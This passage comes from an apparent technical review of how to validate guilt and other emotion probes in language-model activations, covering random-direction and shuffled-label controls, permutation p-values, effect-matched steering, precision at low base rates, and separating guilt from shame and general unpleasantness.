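Real activations vary far more along some axes than others. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 640 on one axis and 1 on each of the others. The first axis then accounts for 99% of the variance. A random direction's entry for that axis is typically about 1/64, so the axis contributes a standard deviation of about 10 to the scores, while the other 4,095 axes together contribute about 1. A text's score therefore depends almost entirely on its position on that one axis. If guilty texts lie half a standard deviation further along it, perhaps because they are longer,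 about half of all random directions will have an AUC close to 0.64 and most of the others will have one close to 0.36.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found a similar problem in published work on whether models recognise that someone is testing them. In the 400 texts used for scoring, the "testing" examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so surface form alone largely predicted the label. A direction that carried no information about testing still recovered a substantial fraction of each published score.

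Random directions don't always do well. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, on 100 texts from each of two datasets. The average over many random directions is always close to 0.5, since the opposite of a direction that scores 0.64 scores 0.36, so this result is informative because the ten draws varied little. The contrast with Noël's result may come from the choice of token. Noël averaged over the whole prompt, while the 2026 paper used the last token, whose activation may depend less on length and format.

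### Control tasks and shuffled labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea of testing a probe on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising.

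Researchers still use control tasks, for example Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

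To check a guilt probe, researchers can shuffle the labels of the training texts, retrain the probe, and test it against the true labels. When Bollepally and colleagues did this, their probe's accuracy fell almost to chance. This kind of result shows that the original probe's accuracy depends on the labels, but it doesn't show that the labels stand for an emotion. If guilty texts are longer, a probe that detects only length will also lose its accuracy, on average, when it is retrained on shuffled labels.

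A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's could show whether a probe memorises plots. Suppose a collection has ten stories for each combination of topic and emotion. The researcher would give all ten the same random label, then train the probe on some stories from each combination and test it on the others. If the probe predicts the random labels of the test stories, it has learned them from similar stories in the training set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related method, shuffling whole sequences of labels instead of single ones.

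### From easy controls to hard ones

Uniformly random directions are the easiest control to beat. The table lists five kinds, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Control | How to make it | What a guilt direction shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions | Draw every entry from the same normal distribution and rescale to length one | Most directions don't separate the texts as well |
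| Random directions matched to the covariance of the activations | Subtract the average activation from each text's activation, multiply by a random normal number, and add up the results | Large variation along a direction isn't enough |
| Directions from shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole recipe | The recipe needs the real labels |
| Directions for unrelated concepts | Apply the recipe to other labels, such as indoor and outdoor scenes | Not every meaningful direction works as well |
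| Directions for other negative emotions | Apply the recipe to fear, sadness or anger | The result isn't due to unpleasantness alone |

For a difference of means, covariance matching and label shuffling give similar directions, because the difference between two random halves of a collection tends to lie along the axes where the texts vary most. Researchers can also get directions for unrelated concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts, each with its own direction. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information, compares each chosen direction with 20 others from the same autoencoder rather than with uniformly random vectors. A uniformly random vector is nearly at right angles to the region where activations normally lie, so adding it may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to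 the concept.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much harder some of these controls are to beat than others. They computed a direction from 128 pairs of examples and used it to steer Alibaba's Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. They compared its effect with that of 320 uniformly random directions, 320 random directions within the eight main axes of the activations, and 320 directions computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. The cosines of these directions with the real one had standard deviations of 0.014, 0.338 and 0.577, respectively. Four of the swapped-label directions had an effect at least as large as the real direction's, and none of the other random directions did.

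Those four directions had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real direction, so they were nearly copies of it. This happens when the differences within pairs mostly lie along one line, because averaging them after flipping some of their signs often gives a direction along the same line, once rescaled to the same strength. Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem. A guilt direction that fails to beat shuffled labels may therefore have been compared with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result. In a later experiment, they swapped the labels in exactly half the pairs in each block of 16, which makes the average difference cancel out.

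### Computing a p-value

The random directions need the same freedom as the real one. If the researcher tried 40 layers for guilt and kept the best, each random draw should also include 40 layers and keep the best. The sign matters too, because the guilt direction points towards guilt by construction and a random direction points either way. A fair procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the guilt direction on the training texts, choose its layer on the validation texts, and measure its AUROC on the test texts.
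2. For each of 999 random draws, draw one direction per layer and give it whichever sign makes the guilty training texts score higher.
3. Choose the layer for each draw on the validation texts, then measure the AUROC on the test texts.
4. Count the draws that do at least as well as the guilt direction, add one, and divide by 1,000.

If 12 of the 999 random directions do at least as well as the guilt direction, p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The added 1 in each sum counts the guilt direction itself. If it were another random draw, each of the 1,000 possible ranks would be equally likely, and it would rank 13th or better 13 times in 1,000. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact for shuffled labels, for instance that every shuffle gives a different grouping and none reproduces the real one. Without the added 1, a direction that outperformed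 every random direction would get a p-value of zero, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) describes as a common fault in statistical software.

The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. With ten random directions, the smallest possible value is 1/11, or 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of Luo and colleagues' 320 uniformly random directions matched the real one, which gives 1/321, or 0.003. They multiplied this by three because they had three groups of controls.

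*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for probes of whether a medical answer was correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best-layer scores ranged from 0.497 to 0.622. The fair comparison is with these best-layer scores, which leaves a much smaller gap than comparing with the average.

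If the researcher chooses the sign on the test texts instead, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is the right measure for both kinds of direction. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, gives the example of a nuisance variable with an AUROC of 0.428, which is as informative as an AUROC of 0.572. It also warns against controls that can't fail, such as a probe on the input embedding of a final token that is the same in every example.

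On some measures, almost any learned direction will score far above random ones. Zhao found that a learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations, more than any of 500 random directions. But a random direction's share must average 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048, that is only 0.049%, so a learned direction can easily exceed it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes 2,552 times as much as removing a random one. Much of that ratio is due to the number of dimensions, since the reduction from removing a random direction is also close to 1/d. The absolute reduction from removing the concept's direction, 66.3% on average, is more informative.

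A probe can have a small p-value without being accurate. With enough draws, an AUROC of 0.66 can be significantly better than random directions that score 0.64. The p-value also treats the texts as fixed, so it doesn't measure how well the probe would do on new ones. The p-value is best reported with the median and highest scores of the random directions.

### Equal size or equal effect

Random controls also matter when researchers steer a model. If adding a guilt vector makes a model apologise more, the usual control is to add random vectors of the same length. But later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so a random vector may barely change the output. In that case, a larger increase in apologies from the guilt vector would show only that the vector has some effect.

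Luo and colleagues instead match the effect on unrelated text. They run neutral prompts with and without each vector and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then adjust each vector's length until the divergence is about 0.1. For small additions, the divergence is approximately

½ c² vᵀFv

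where v is the direction, c is the multiplier and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times larger for guilt than for a random direction, the random vector needs to be ten times as long to have an equal effect. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a study of injected pain directions, likewise rescales random vectors to match the change in next-token probabilities.

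With effects matched in this way, the uniformly random directions in *SteerCheck* produced 27% of the real direction's change in behaviour on average. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one produced 73%. Beating uniformly random directions is therefore weak evidence that the exact direction matters. If the same holds for guilt, a vector for general unpleasantness could produce most of a guilt vector's effect, because the two are likely to have a cosine well above zero. These percentages come from one behaviour at one layer of one model and may not hold for others.

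### Eight emotion directions against random ones

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough random controls for emotion directions. The researchers used 7,417 GoEmotions comments to compute directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust in two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. Each direction is the average activation for one emotion minus the average of the other seven. They chose a layer by how well the directions classified emotions, then tested whether the directions helped separate positive from negative film reviews, tweets and Amazon reviews. These eight directions span only seven dimensions, so the controls for the tests below use random seven-dimensional spaces.

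| Test | 0.5B, emotion | 0.5B, random | 3B, emotion | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of probes, film reviews | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.868 | 0.675 |
| AUROC of probes, tweets | 0.958 | 0.740 | 0.961 | 0.753 |
| Accuracy lost after equal-sized removal, film reviews (points) | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy lost after equal-sized removal, tweets (points) | 3.17 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.46 |
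| Accuracy on Amazon reviews, trained on film reviews | 93.63% | 92.57% | 95.90% | 95.85% |
| Accuracy on Amazon reviews, trained on tweets | 92.65% | 92.24% | 95.48% | 95.68% |

In the first two rows, the emotion directions clearly beat the random ones. But the random features reached 0.68 to 0.75, so a researcher who assumed that chance was 0.5 would have greatly overestimated how much the emotion directions contributed. These probes combine several projections, so they have more information than a single random direction provides. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that as the number of random projections grew, the accuracy of image classifiers built on them approached that of a classifier on the full activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats random projections as a test of how much information survives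 compression, not as a chance baseline.

For steering, Khan and colleagues combined the eight directions into one that points from negative to positive emotions, and compared it with 50 random directions of equal size. This raw direction had less effect than the strongest random direction in every comparison. A cleaned version, with the main component of neutral comments removed, had more effect than all 50 in every comparison. In the larger model, on tweets and at the highest strength, the raw direction changed the log-odds of a "positive" answer by 0.28, the cleaned version by 1.21, and the strongest random direction by 0.59.

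The cleaning made such a difference because a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral comments at the chosen layers, like the dominant axis in the invented example above. Cleaning also raised the average AUROC for recognising the eight emotions from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one. The same kind of cleaning changed much less in Hollowell's work on Gemma 2 27B. Khan and colleagues don't identify the component. It could reflect length, since one token with an unusually large activation affects the average of a short comment more. The raw directions probably did well in the probes because logistic regression can combine eight scores to cancel a component they share.

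The removal tests show why size matching matters. Removing the whole emotion space lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, while removing random spaces lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5. But removing the emotion space changed the activations much more. When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down to match, the extra loss shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. The results for tweets remained significant after correction for eight comparisons, while those for film reviews did not. Khan and colleagues call both tests exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets. The tests match the size of the change to the activations, but not its effect on the output.

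In the last two rows, a classifier combined the emotion scores with the model's preference for "positive" or "negative" and was tested on 20,000 Amazon reviews without retraining. The emotion directions were clearly better than random directions only in the smaller model after training on film reviews. After training on tweets, their 0.4-point advantage in the smaller model was well within the variation among random directions, and in the larger model the random directions did slightly better.

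The eight emotions don't include guilt, shame or remorse, and the tests measure only whether a text is positive or negative. Guilt is unpleasant, so a guilt direction would probably beat random directions on these tests, but that would be evidence only that the direction represents valence.

### A random feature judged as "confusion"

Random controls can also expose faults in how researchers judge a steered model's output. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that make a model express particular emotions. For each feature, they added its direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, generated seven texts, and had five language models choose which of 12 emotions each text expressed. An emotion counted for a text if at least three of the five models chose it. A feature passed if one emotion counted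 for at least four of the seven texts and no other emotion counted for more than one.

Presa and Oliveira also tested randomly chosen features. One of these made the model write incoherent text, and the judges labelled six of the seven texts as "confusion". The judges had to choose one of the 12 emotions, and "confusion" was the closest description of nonsense. The random feature therefore met the criterion for a confusion feature, although it only disrupted the model's writing. They now include two random features whenever they test a set of candidates.

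Their wider list of 27 emotions includes embarrassment but not guilt or shame. A test of guilt steering could still go wrong in a similar way. If too strong a vector makes a chat model produce stock apologies and refusals, judges may label them as guilt. To detect this, the researcher can also steer with random vectors matched for strength and effect on neutral text, let the judges answer "none of these", and have them rate coherence separately. If the random vectors also produce "guilty" replies, the apologies are probably a side effect of disrupting the model.

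## Testing the probe on naturally occurring text

Most of the texts tested so far were written to serve as examples of an emotion. Most passages in novels, court records or chat logs contain no guilt, and where guilt does appear, the writer often had no reason to make it obvious. A guilt probe meant for such text has to be tested on it, but hardly any such testing has been done. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion vectors over a large collection of documents but didn't measure their accuracy. A brief search found no study that reports how well a guilt, shame or remorse direction performs on ISEAR, on the remorse comments in GoEmotions, or on real confessions and apologies.

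### Fixing the probe before looking

A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the direction, the layer, the way token scores combine into a passage score, and the threshold. The threshold should come from a separate part of the corpus, because natural documents may score higher or lower than stories overall.
2. Cut the rest of the corpus into passages of similar length, remove duplicates, and score every passage.
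3. Sort the passages into bands by score, and draw some from every band, including the lowest.
4. Shuffle them, hide the scores, and have at least two people label each passage using a written definition of guilt.
5. Weight each label by the number of passages it stands for, then calculate AUROC, precision and recall.

Precision is the share of flagged passages that express guilt. Recall is the share of passages expressing guilt that the probe flags. If 200 labelled passages come from a band of 50,000, each gets a weight of 250.

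Khan and colleagues followed the first step strictly in their test on Amazon reviews, adding the true labels only after they had finalized the predictions. The order matters because a large corpus gives researchers many chances to adjust the probe. A researcher who finds court reports among the top passages and changes the layer to get rid of them is using the test documents for training.

People labeling the passages should not see the probe's scores or have the highest-scoring words highlighted. If they know that a passage scored highly, they will look harder for guilt in it, and highlighting shows them where to look. They should also answer separate questions about whether the passage names guilt, whether anyone in it feels guilty, and whether the situation would make most people feel guilty, because a probe could do well on one of these and badly on another.

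### When guilt is rare

A probe that does well in laboratory tests can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. For example, suppose 500 of 100,000 passages (1 in 200) express guilt, and a probe detects 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 400 passages that express guilt (0.8 × 500) and 4,975 that don't (0.05 × 99,500), so only 7.4% of its 5,375 flags will be correct.

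The same probe looks excellent when guilt is common:

| Share of passages that express guilt | Flagged out of 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42,500 | 40,000 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 12,500 | 8,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 200 | 5,375 | 400 | 7.4% |

A balanced dataset such as VIC corresponds to the first row. AUROC is the same in all three rows, so it does not reveal the differences between them. It is 0.96 if the scores of guilty and other passages are normally distributed with equal spread.

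Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. Under the same assumption, a threshold high enough to make half the flags correct would identify only about 160 of the 500 guilty passages.

Even with a precision of 7.4%, the probe is a reasonable first filter for human readers, because a flagged passage is 15 times as likely to express guilt as one picked at random. But the number of flags is a poor measure of how many passages express guilt. If that number doubled to 1,000, the number of flags would rise by only 7%, from 5,375 to 5,750.

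Measuring recall takes many labels when guilt is rare. In the example, the probe misses 100 guilty passages, which are among the 94,625 it doesn't flag. If people label 500 of the unflagged passages at random, there is a 59% chance that they find no guilty ones, and the probe will seem to have perfect recall. If they find one, it counts as 189 missed passages in the estimate, and the estimated recall drops to 68%. They would need to label about 9,500 passages to find ten guilty ones.

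Sampling by score band reduces the labeling needed. Many of the missed passages probably score just below the threshold, so the researcher can sample more heavily there. The researcher can also collect passages that express guilt without using the probe, for instance by searching for "never forgive myself" or taking posts from a forum where people confess. Recall is easy to measure on these passages, but the result covers only the kinds of guilt found by the search or in the forum.

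### What the highest-scoring passages can show

Most published checks on natural text omit the sampling and cover only the highest-scoring text. Sofroniew and colleagues used documents from Common Corpus (openly licensed text), parts of The Pile (a mixture of text from many sources, often used to train models), LMSYS Chat 1M (a million real conversations with chatbots), and another set of conversations between people and assistants. They projected Claude's activations onto the emotion vectors and printed excerpts from the highest-scoring documents for various emotions, highlighting tokens above the 90th percentile. They report that text illustrating an emotion scored highly on the matching vector.

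This is some evidence that the vectors work outside the training stories. But the researchers didn't label a sample of the documents, and they report no AUROC, precision or recall for any vector. They also don't discuss the guilty vector separately in their written account of the sweep. The highlighting adds little evidence, since a tenth of all scores lie above the 90th percentile whatever the vectors represent.

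Reading only the top-ranked passages doesn't show what a probe misses, because the missed passages rank lower. For example, if 50 of the 500 guilty passages were open confessions, such as "I can't forgive myself for what I did to her", a probe that detected only those 50 could have the same 20 confessions at the top of its ranking as a probe that detected all 500. A reader who saw only those 20 would think the probes equally good, and wouldn't notice that the first had missed a passage about a man who keeps offering to mend his sister's fence.

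Even within a passage, the highest-scoring token can mislead. Hollowell assembled 47,274 documents from the same four sources for his study of Gemma 2 27B. At least 52% of the 171 vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept by themselves. When a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the vectors just detect emotion words, but it doesn't show what they do detect. Hollowell cites earlier work in which activations at punctuation marks and names summarised the sentiment of a text, so a peak on a comma may still reflect the text's emotion, or it may come from an unusual activation that has nothing to do with emotion. Labelling whole passages avoids having to decide between these explanations.

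Top passages are more useful for discovering that a direction represents something other than its label. To find out whether Claude represents an inner state that a speaker doesn't express, Sofroniew and colleagues also had a model write dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another, then computed difference-of-means vectors for the felt emotion. In the natural documents, the "anger" vector responded to people saying "I am not angry", and the "desperation" vector to somebody insisting that "it's just family stuff". The researchers concluded that these vectors represent the deflection of an emotion rather than the emotion itself.

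The deflection vectors had very low cosine similarity to the story vectors for the same emotions. If the same is true of guilt, a guilt vector computed from stories could miss the guilt of a woman who insists she has nothing to apologise for, even though her denial might be the best evidence of guilt in the document.

### A probe that worked only on its own dialogues

The logistic probe that failed on natural documents covered 15 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues meant it to track a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker expressed it. They trained it on five kinds of transcripts, each of which began with a description of how the speaker felt. They held out 10% of the data for testing, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

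| What the speaker does after the description | Accuracy on held-out transcripts |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it and displays another | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 76% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 83% |

All five results are far above chance, but on natural documents the scores were very low and the top passages showed little emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect overfitting. They add that a model may represent a speaker's emotion continuously but in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or may retrieve it only when it becomes relevant.

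The held-out transcripts were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because they came from the same five sets of prompts as the training transcripts. Those prompts instruct the writing model to state the speaker's real emotion in the opening description, and few natural documents begin that way. Later tokens can draw on that description, so the probe may have learned to recover an emotion word from earlier in the text.

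The accuracies in the table fit this explanation fairly well. The probe did slightly worse when speakers expressed the emotion than when they hid it, which would be odd if it were detecting emotion. Its accuracy was lowest on the neutral-topic transcripts, where a model had added only the opening description to an existing conversation. In the other four kinds, the model was given the speaker's emotion before it wrote the speaker's words, so those words could contain traces of the emotion that a probe can learn even if a reader wouldn't notice them. A stricter test would train the probe on four kinds of transcript and test it on the fifth.

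The failure on natural documents is not quite conclusive either. The probe was meant to detect emotions that speakers don't show, so a passage with no visible emotion could still be a correct detection. The low scores are stronger evidence of failure, since novels often say what a character feels and then have the character talk about something else. A better test would use such passages and label them with the emotion stated earlier in the text.

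The accuracies are for the 15 emotions together, so they don't show how the probe would have done on guilt. But a probe can be right 83% of the time on held-out synthetic text and still find nothing recognisable in natural documents, so a high score on new "guilty" stories from the same generator is weak evidence that a guilt probe will work on a novel or a chat log.

### Average scores on two corpora

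In *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), DEJAN AI describes a different check on its Gemma 4 31B vectors. It projected 5,000 samples from The Pile and 5,000 from LMSYS Chat 1M onto the vectors at layer 40, then averaged the scores for each emotion. The same five emotions scored highest in both corpora, in the same order: reflective, lonely, desperate, grief-stricken and heartbroken. The averages were also nearly equal, for example 0.060 and 0.062 for "reflective". *Gemotions* lists the top ten emotions for each corpus, and neither "guilty" nor "ashamed" is among them.

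DEJAN AI argues that such similar rankings from two very different corpora suggest that the vectors capture real properties of the text. But different corpora ought to differ in their emotions. People often ask chatbots for help with code and homework, so loneliness and grief seem unlikely to be among the strongest emotions in their conversations.

A constant offset explains the rankings better. The vectors are centred on the average of Gemini's short stories, and all natural text probably differs from those stories in some consistent way. That difference shifts each emotion's average score by a fixed amount. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the stories averaged (3, 1, 1), the raw guilt vector was (1, 1, 0) and the raw shame vector was (1, 0, 1). If natural text averages (2, 2, 0), it scores the same as the stories on guilt but 1.41 lower on shame, whatever the documents are about.

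Subtracting each vector's average score on the corpus removes this offset and leaves the differences between passages. Whether those differences have anything to do with guilt can't be determined from averages over 5,000 samples, only by examining individual passages.

### Transfer between labelled datasets

Testing a probe on datasets of human writing that already have emotion labels takes less work than labelling a new corpus. It is also an easier test, because most texts in these datasets express some emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, used four datasets: tweets, everyday dialogues, reports from crowd-enVENT, and texts written by a language model. They computed directions for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using at most 200 texts per emotion. They then tested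 each direction on pairs of texts, one expressing its emotion and one expressing another. They counted the direction as correct if the text expressing its emotion projected further along it.

Directions for the same emotion were similar across datasets, and using a direction from one dataset on another had little effect on accuracy. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so this is encouraging for training on synthetic texts. But the test is close to measuring AUROC and has the same limitations. It compares texts only within a dataset, so neither an offset between datasets nor the rarity of an emotion affects the result. It therefore doesn't show that a threshold chosen on stories will work on tweets. The prompts also directed the model's attention to emotion, which a plain document doesn't do.

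Maheswaran and Desarkar also trained ordinary logistic probes on each dataset and tested them on other texts from the same one. These are the best accuracies at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token:

| Texts | Text alone | With an instruction to identify the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 97% | 97% |
| crowd-enVENT reports | 73% | 81% |
| Tweets | 57% | 81% |

The probes did best on the synthetic texts, the kind most emotion vectors come from. The datasets differ in more than who wrote them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of synthetic writing alone. The everyday dialogues are an exception to the pattern, with 100% accuracy in this model. In the 1B Llama model, accuracy on the dialogues was only 71%, while accuracy on the other datasets changed by three points or less, so the 100% may come from a fault in the data.

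The instruction made a large difference for tweets, so a probe run over plain documents may miss emotions that the model would represent if a prompt asked about them. Adding the instruction to every passage, however, makes the activations at the last token partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. A researcher who adds it should also compare the probe with asking the model whether the passage expresses guilt.

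Khan and colleagues considered transfer when choosing a layer. They measured AUROC on held-back GoEmotions comments and on EmpatheticDialogues, for the seven emotions that the two datasets share in their study. Each layer's score depended mostly on the lower of the two average AUROCs, so a layer couldn't be chosen for doing well on Reddit comments alone. This is a sensible way to choose a layer for natural text, but it means that EmpatheticDialogues is no longer an independent test of the chosen layer.

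Neither study tested guilt or shame, although crowd-enVENT and EmpatheticDialogues have labels for both. *Emotion2Skill* included remorse but reports accuracy by layer only for all 27 emotions together. A researcher could test guilt without much difficulty by computing a guilt direction from synthetic stories, fixing the layer, and measuring how well the direction separates the roughly 1,100 guilt reports in ISEAR from the reports for each of the other six emotions. Repeating this on crowd-enVENT would show whether the result holds for other writers. Success on the remorse comments in GoEmotions would add less, because counting words could probably identify many of them.

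### Typical false alarms

Nobody appears to have counted a guilt probe's false positives in natural text. Court reports are an obvious place to look for them, since they often use the word "guilty" and mostly describe verdicts. The prompts for synthetic stories ban that word, so a direction derived from the stories isn't specifically fitted to it, but the word may still score highly in early layers. Claude's later layers discounted emotion words after "not", so they may also discount "guilty" when it describes a verdict. A few dozen sentences such as "The jury found her guilty on two counts" would be enough to test this.

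Formulaic apologies are a bigger risk in chat logs, where assistants often apologise for "the confusion". Sofroniew and colleagues compared the current speaker's "sorry" vector with their vectors for the other speaker's emotions. The closest was "angry", with a cosine similarity of 0.36, followed by "guilty" at 0.34. When they added the other speaker's "angry" vector to the activations, Claude answered a plain greeting by apologising for "the inconvenience". A customer's anger may therefore be enough to raise the guilt score of a routine reply. The researchers note that the overlap may partly come from the synthetic dialogues used to compute the vectors.

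A routine apology is probably a false alarm if the probe is meant to find people who feel guilty, but not if it is meant to predict apologetic language. The labellers need a rule for such apologies before they start, because a large collection of chat logs could contain thousands of them.

Accusations share much of their content with guilt stories. "You ruined her life and you don't even care" describes a harm and the person responsible, but the speaker is angry and the accused may feel nothing. Claude's guilty vector makes the token "blamed" more likely, but that word fits an accused person as well as one who feels guilty. Plain reports of wrongdoing raise the same problem. In one of the "guilty" stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published, a manager has skipped a safety inspection, nearly causing a death, and falsified the paperwork. A news report could describe the same events without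 mentioning that anyone feels guilty. Scoring both versions would show how much the probe depends on the events alone.

The labelled sample also shows which kinds of false alarm are common enough to matter. If 3,000 of the 4,975 false alarms in the earlier example were court reports, excluding court reports would raise precision from 7.4% to 17%. This assumes that none of the 400 correctly flagged passages came from court reports, which is unlikely because some defendants express remorse at sentencing.

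## Telling guilt from shame, and both from negative feeling in general

Besides producing false positives on accusations and court reports, a guilt probe can respond to anything unpleasant. Guilty texts are nearly always unpleasant and neutral texts are not, so a probe can separate them by detecting unpleasantness alone.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, guilty texts average (4, 2, 1) and neutral texts average (1, 1, 1). If the first entry represents unpleasantness, a probe that uses only that entry separates the two averages by 3, while the guilt vector computed against neutral texts separates them by 3.16. A probe that measures only unpleasantness therefore achieves 95% of the guilt vector's separation, and the two probes could have nearly the same AUROC on real texts.

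### Tests that an unpleasantness probe would fail

The easiest test replaces the neutral texts with sad and frightened ones. A probe that detects only unpleasantness may well score a text about a forgotten birthday lower than one about a funeral, so its AUROC for guilt against grief could fall below 0.5. The test needs both kinds of text because sadness usually involves low arousal and fear high arousal, so a probe that relies on arousal might do well against one and badly against the other. It also helps to have readers rate how unpleasant each text is, and to compare only texts with similar ratings.

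Guilt is harder to distinguish from shame than from sadness or fear. An ashamed person, like a guilty one, feels bad about himself or something he did. A guilt probe can therefore distinguish guilt from sadness and fear by detecting self-reproach of any kind, and only testing it on texts about shame would reveal this.

Another test removes valence from the direction. The researcher computes a valence direction u by subtracting the average activation of unpleasant texts from that of pleasant ones, leaving guilt and shame out of both sets, and rescales it to length one. The guilt direction v then becomes

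v′ = v − (v·u)u

In the example, u is (−1, 0, 0), and the guilt vector (3, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0). Guilty texts now score 2 on average and neutral texts score 1. Angry texts, which average (4, 1, 1), also score 1, although they scored nearly as high as guilty texts before the removal.

In a real model, several directions may carry valence, and removing one leaves the others. The researcher can check for remaining valence by testing the cleaned direction on joyful against sad texts, where its AUROC should be close to 0.5. Its AUROC for guilty against neutral texts will probably drop, which is acceptable because guilt is unpleasant, but it should still rank guilty texts above sad and frightened ones. Removing the main components of neutral text is no substitute for removing valence, since in Gemma 2 27B that step slightly strengthened the vectors' correlation with human ratings of pleasantness.

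A confusion matrix shows all these comparisons at once. The researcher scores each text on several emotion directions, centres the scores, takes the highest as the prediction, and counts the predictions for each true label. Here is an invented matrix with 100 texts per label:

| True label | Predicted guilt | Predicted shame | Predicted sadness | Predicted fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 52 | 31 | 12 | 5 |
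| Shame | 33 | 49 | 13 | 5 |
| Sadness | 8 | 9 | 75 | 8 |
| Fear | 3 | 4 | 9 | 84 |

The overall accuracy is 65%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but that figure doesn't show how often guilt and shame are confused with each other. Of the 200 texts about guilt or shame, 165 get one of those two labels, but only 101 of the 165 (61%) get the right one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two. These directions detect bad feelings about oneself but barely distinguish guilt from shame.

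The twelve prompts from Sofroniew and colleagues come closest to such a matrix, since they include a dead dog for sadness and a break-in for fear as well as the forgotten birthday. The vector for each prompt's intended emotion generally scored highest, which is some evidence that the guilty vector represents more than unpleasantness. But the set has only one prompt per emotion, and none for shame.

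### How close the two vectors lie

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the main axes along which their 171 emotion vectors differ. The first explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on the first axis correlates with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and position on the second correlates with rated arousal at 0.66. The ratings therefore account for about 66% and 44% of the variation in position. The researchers don't find this structure surprising, and expect that a simple text encoder applied to the same stories might give a similar picture.

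Guilt and shame are both unpleasant, so the first axis probably doesn't separate them much. Unless they differ in arousal, the difference between them lies mostly in the 59% of the variance that the two axes leave out. The plots of emotions that researchers often draw on these two axes are therefore weak evidence of whether the model separates guilt from shame.

Sofroniew and colleagues list the five tokens that each of twelve vectors promotes most. "Guilt" and "shame" are both in the list for "guilty", but neither is in the lists for "sad", "afraid", "nervous", "angry" or "desperate". If the guilty vector represented only unpleasantness, its list should look more like those. The lists can't show whether the vector is specific to guilt rather than shame, because "ashamed" isn't one of the twelve.

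A replication of the Anthropic study on one of Google's Gemma models placed guilt and shame in the same cluster. This is only weak evidence that the two are close, because such clusters tend to be large. Sorting 171 vectors into ten clusters, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for Claude, puts an average of about 17 in each.

The cosine between the guilt and shame vectors would be more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues show the cosines for all pairs of emotions in a heat map, but their discussion doesn't give the value for guilt and shame. This value would also depend on the comparison set, and published results for a "pain" direction show how large this effect can be in real models.

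### A direction called pain

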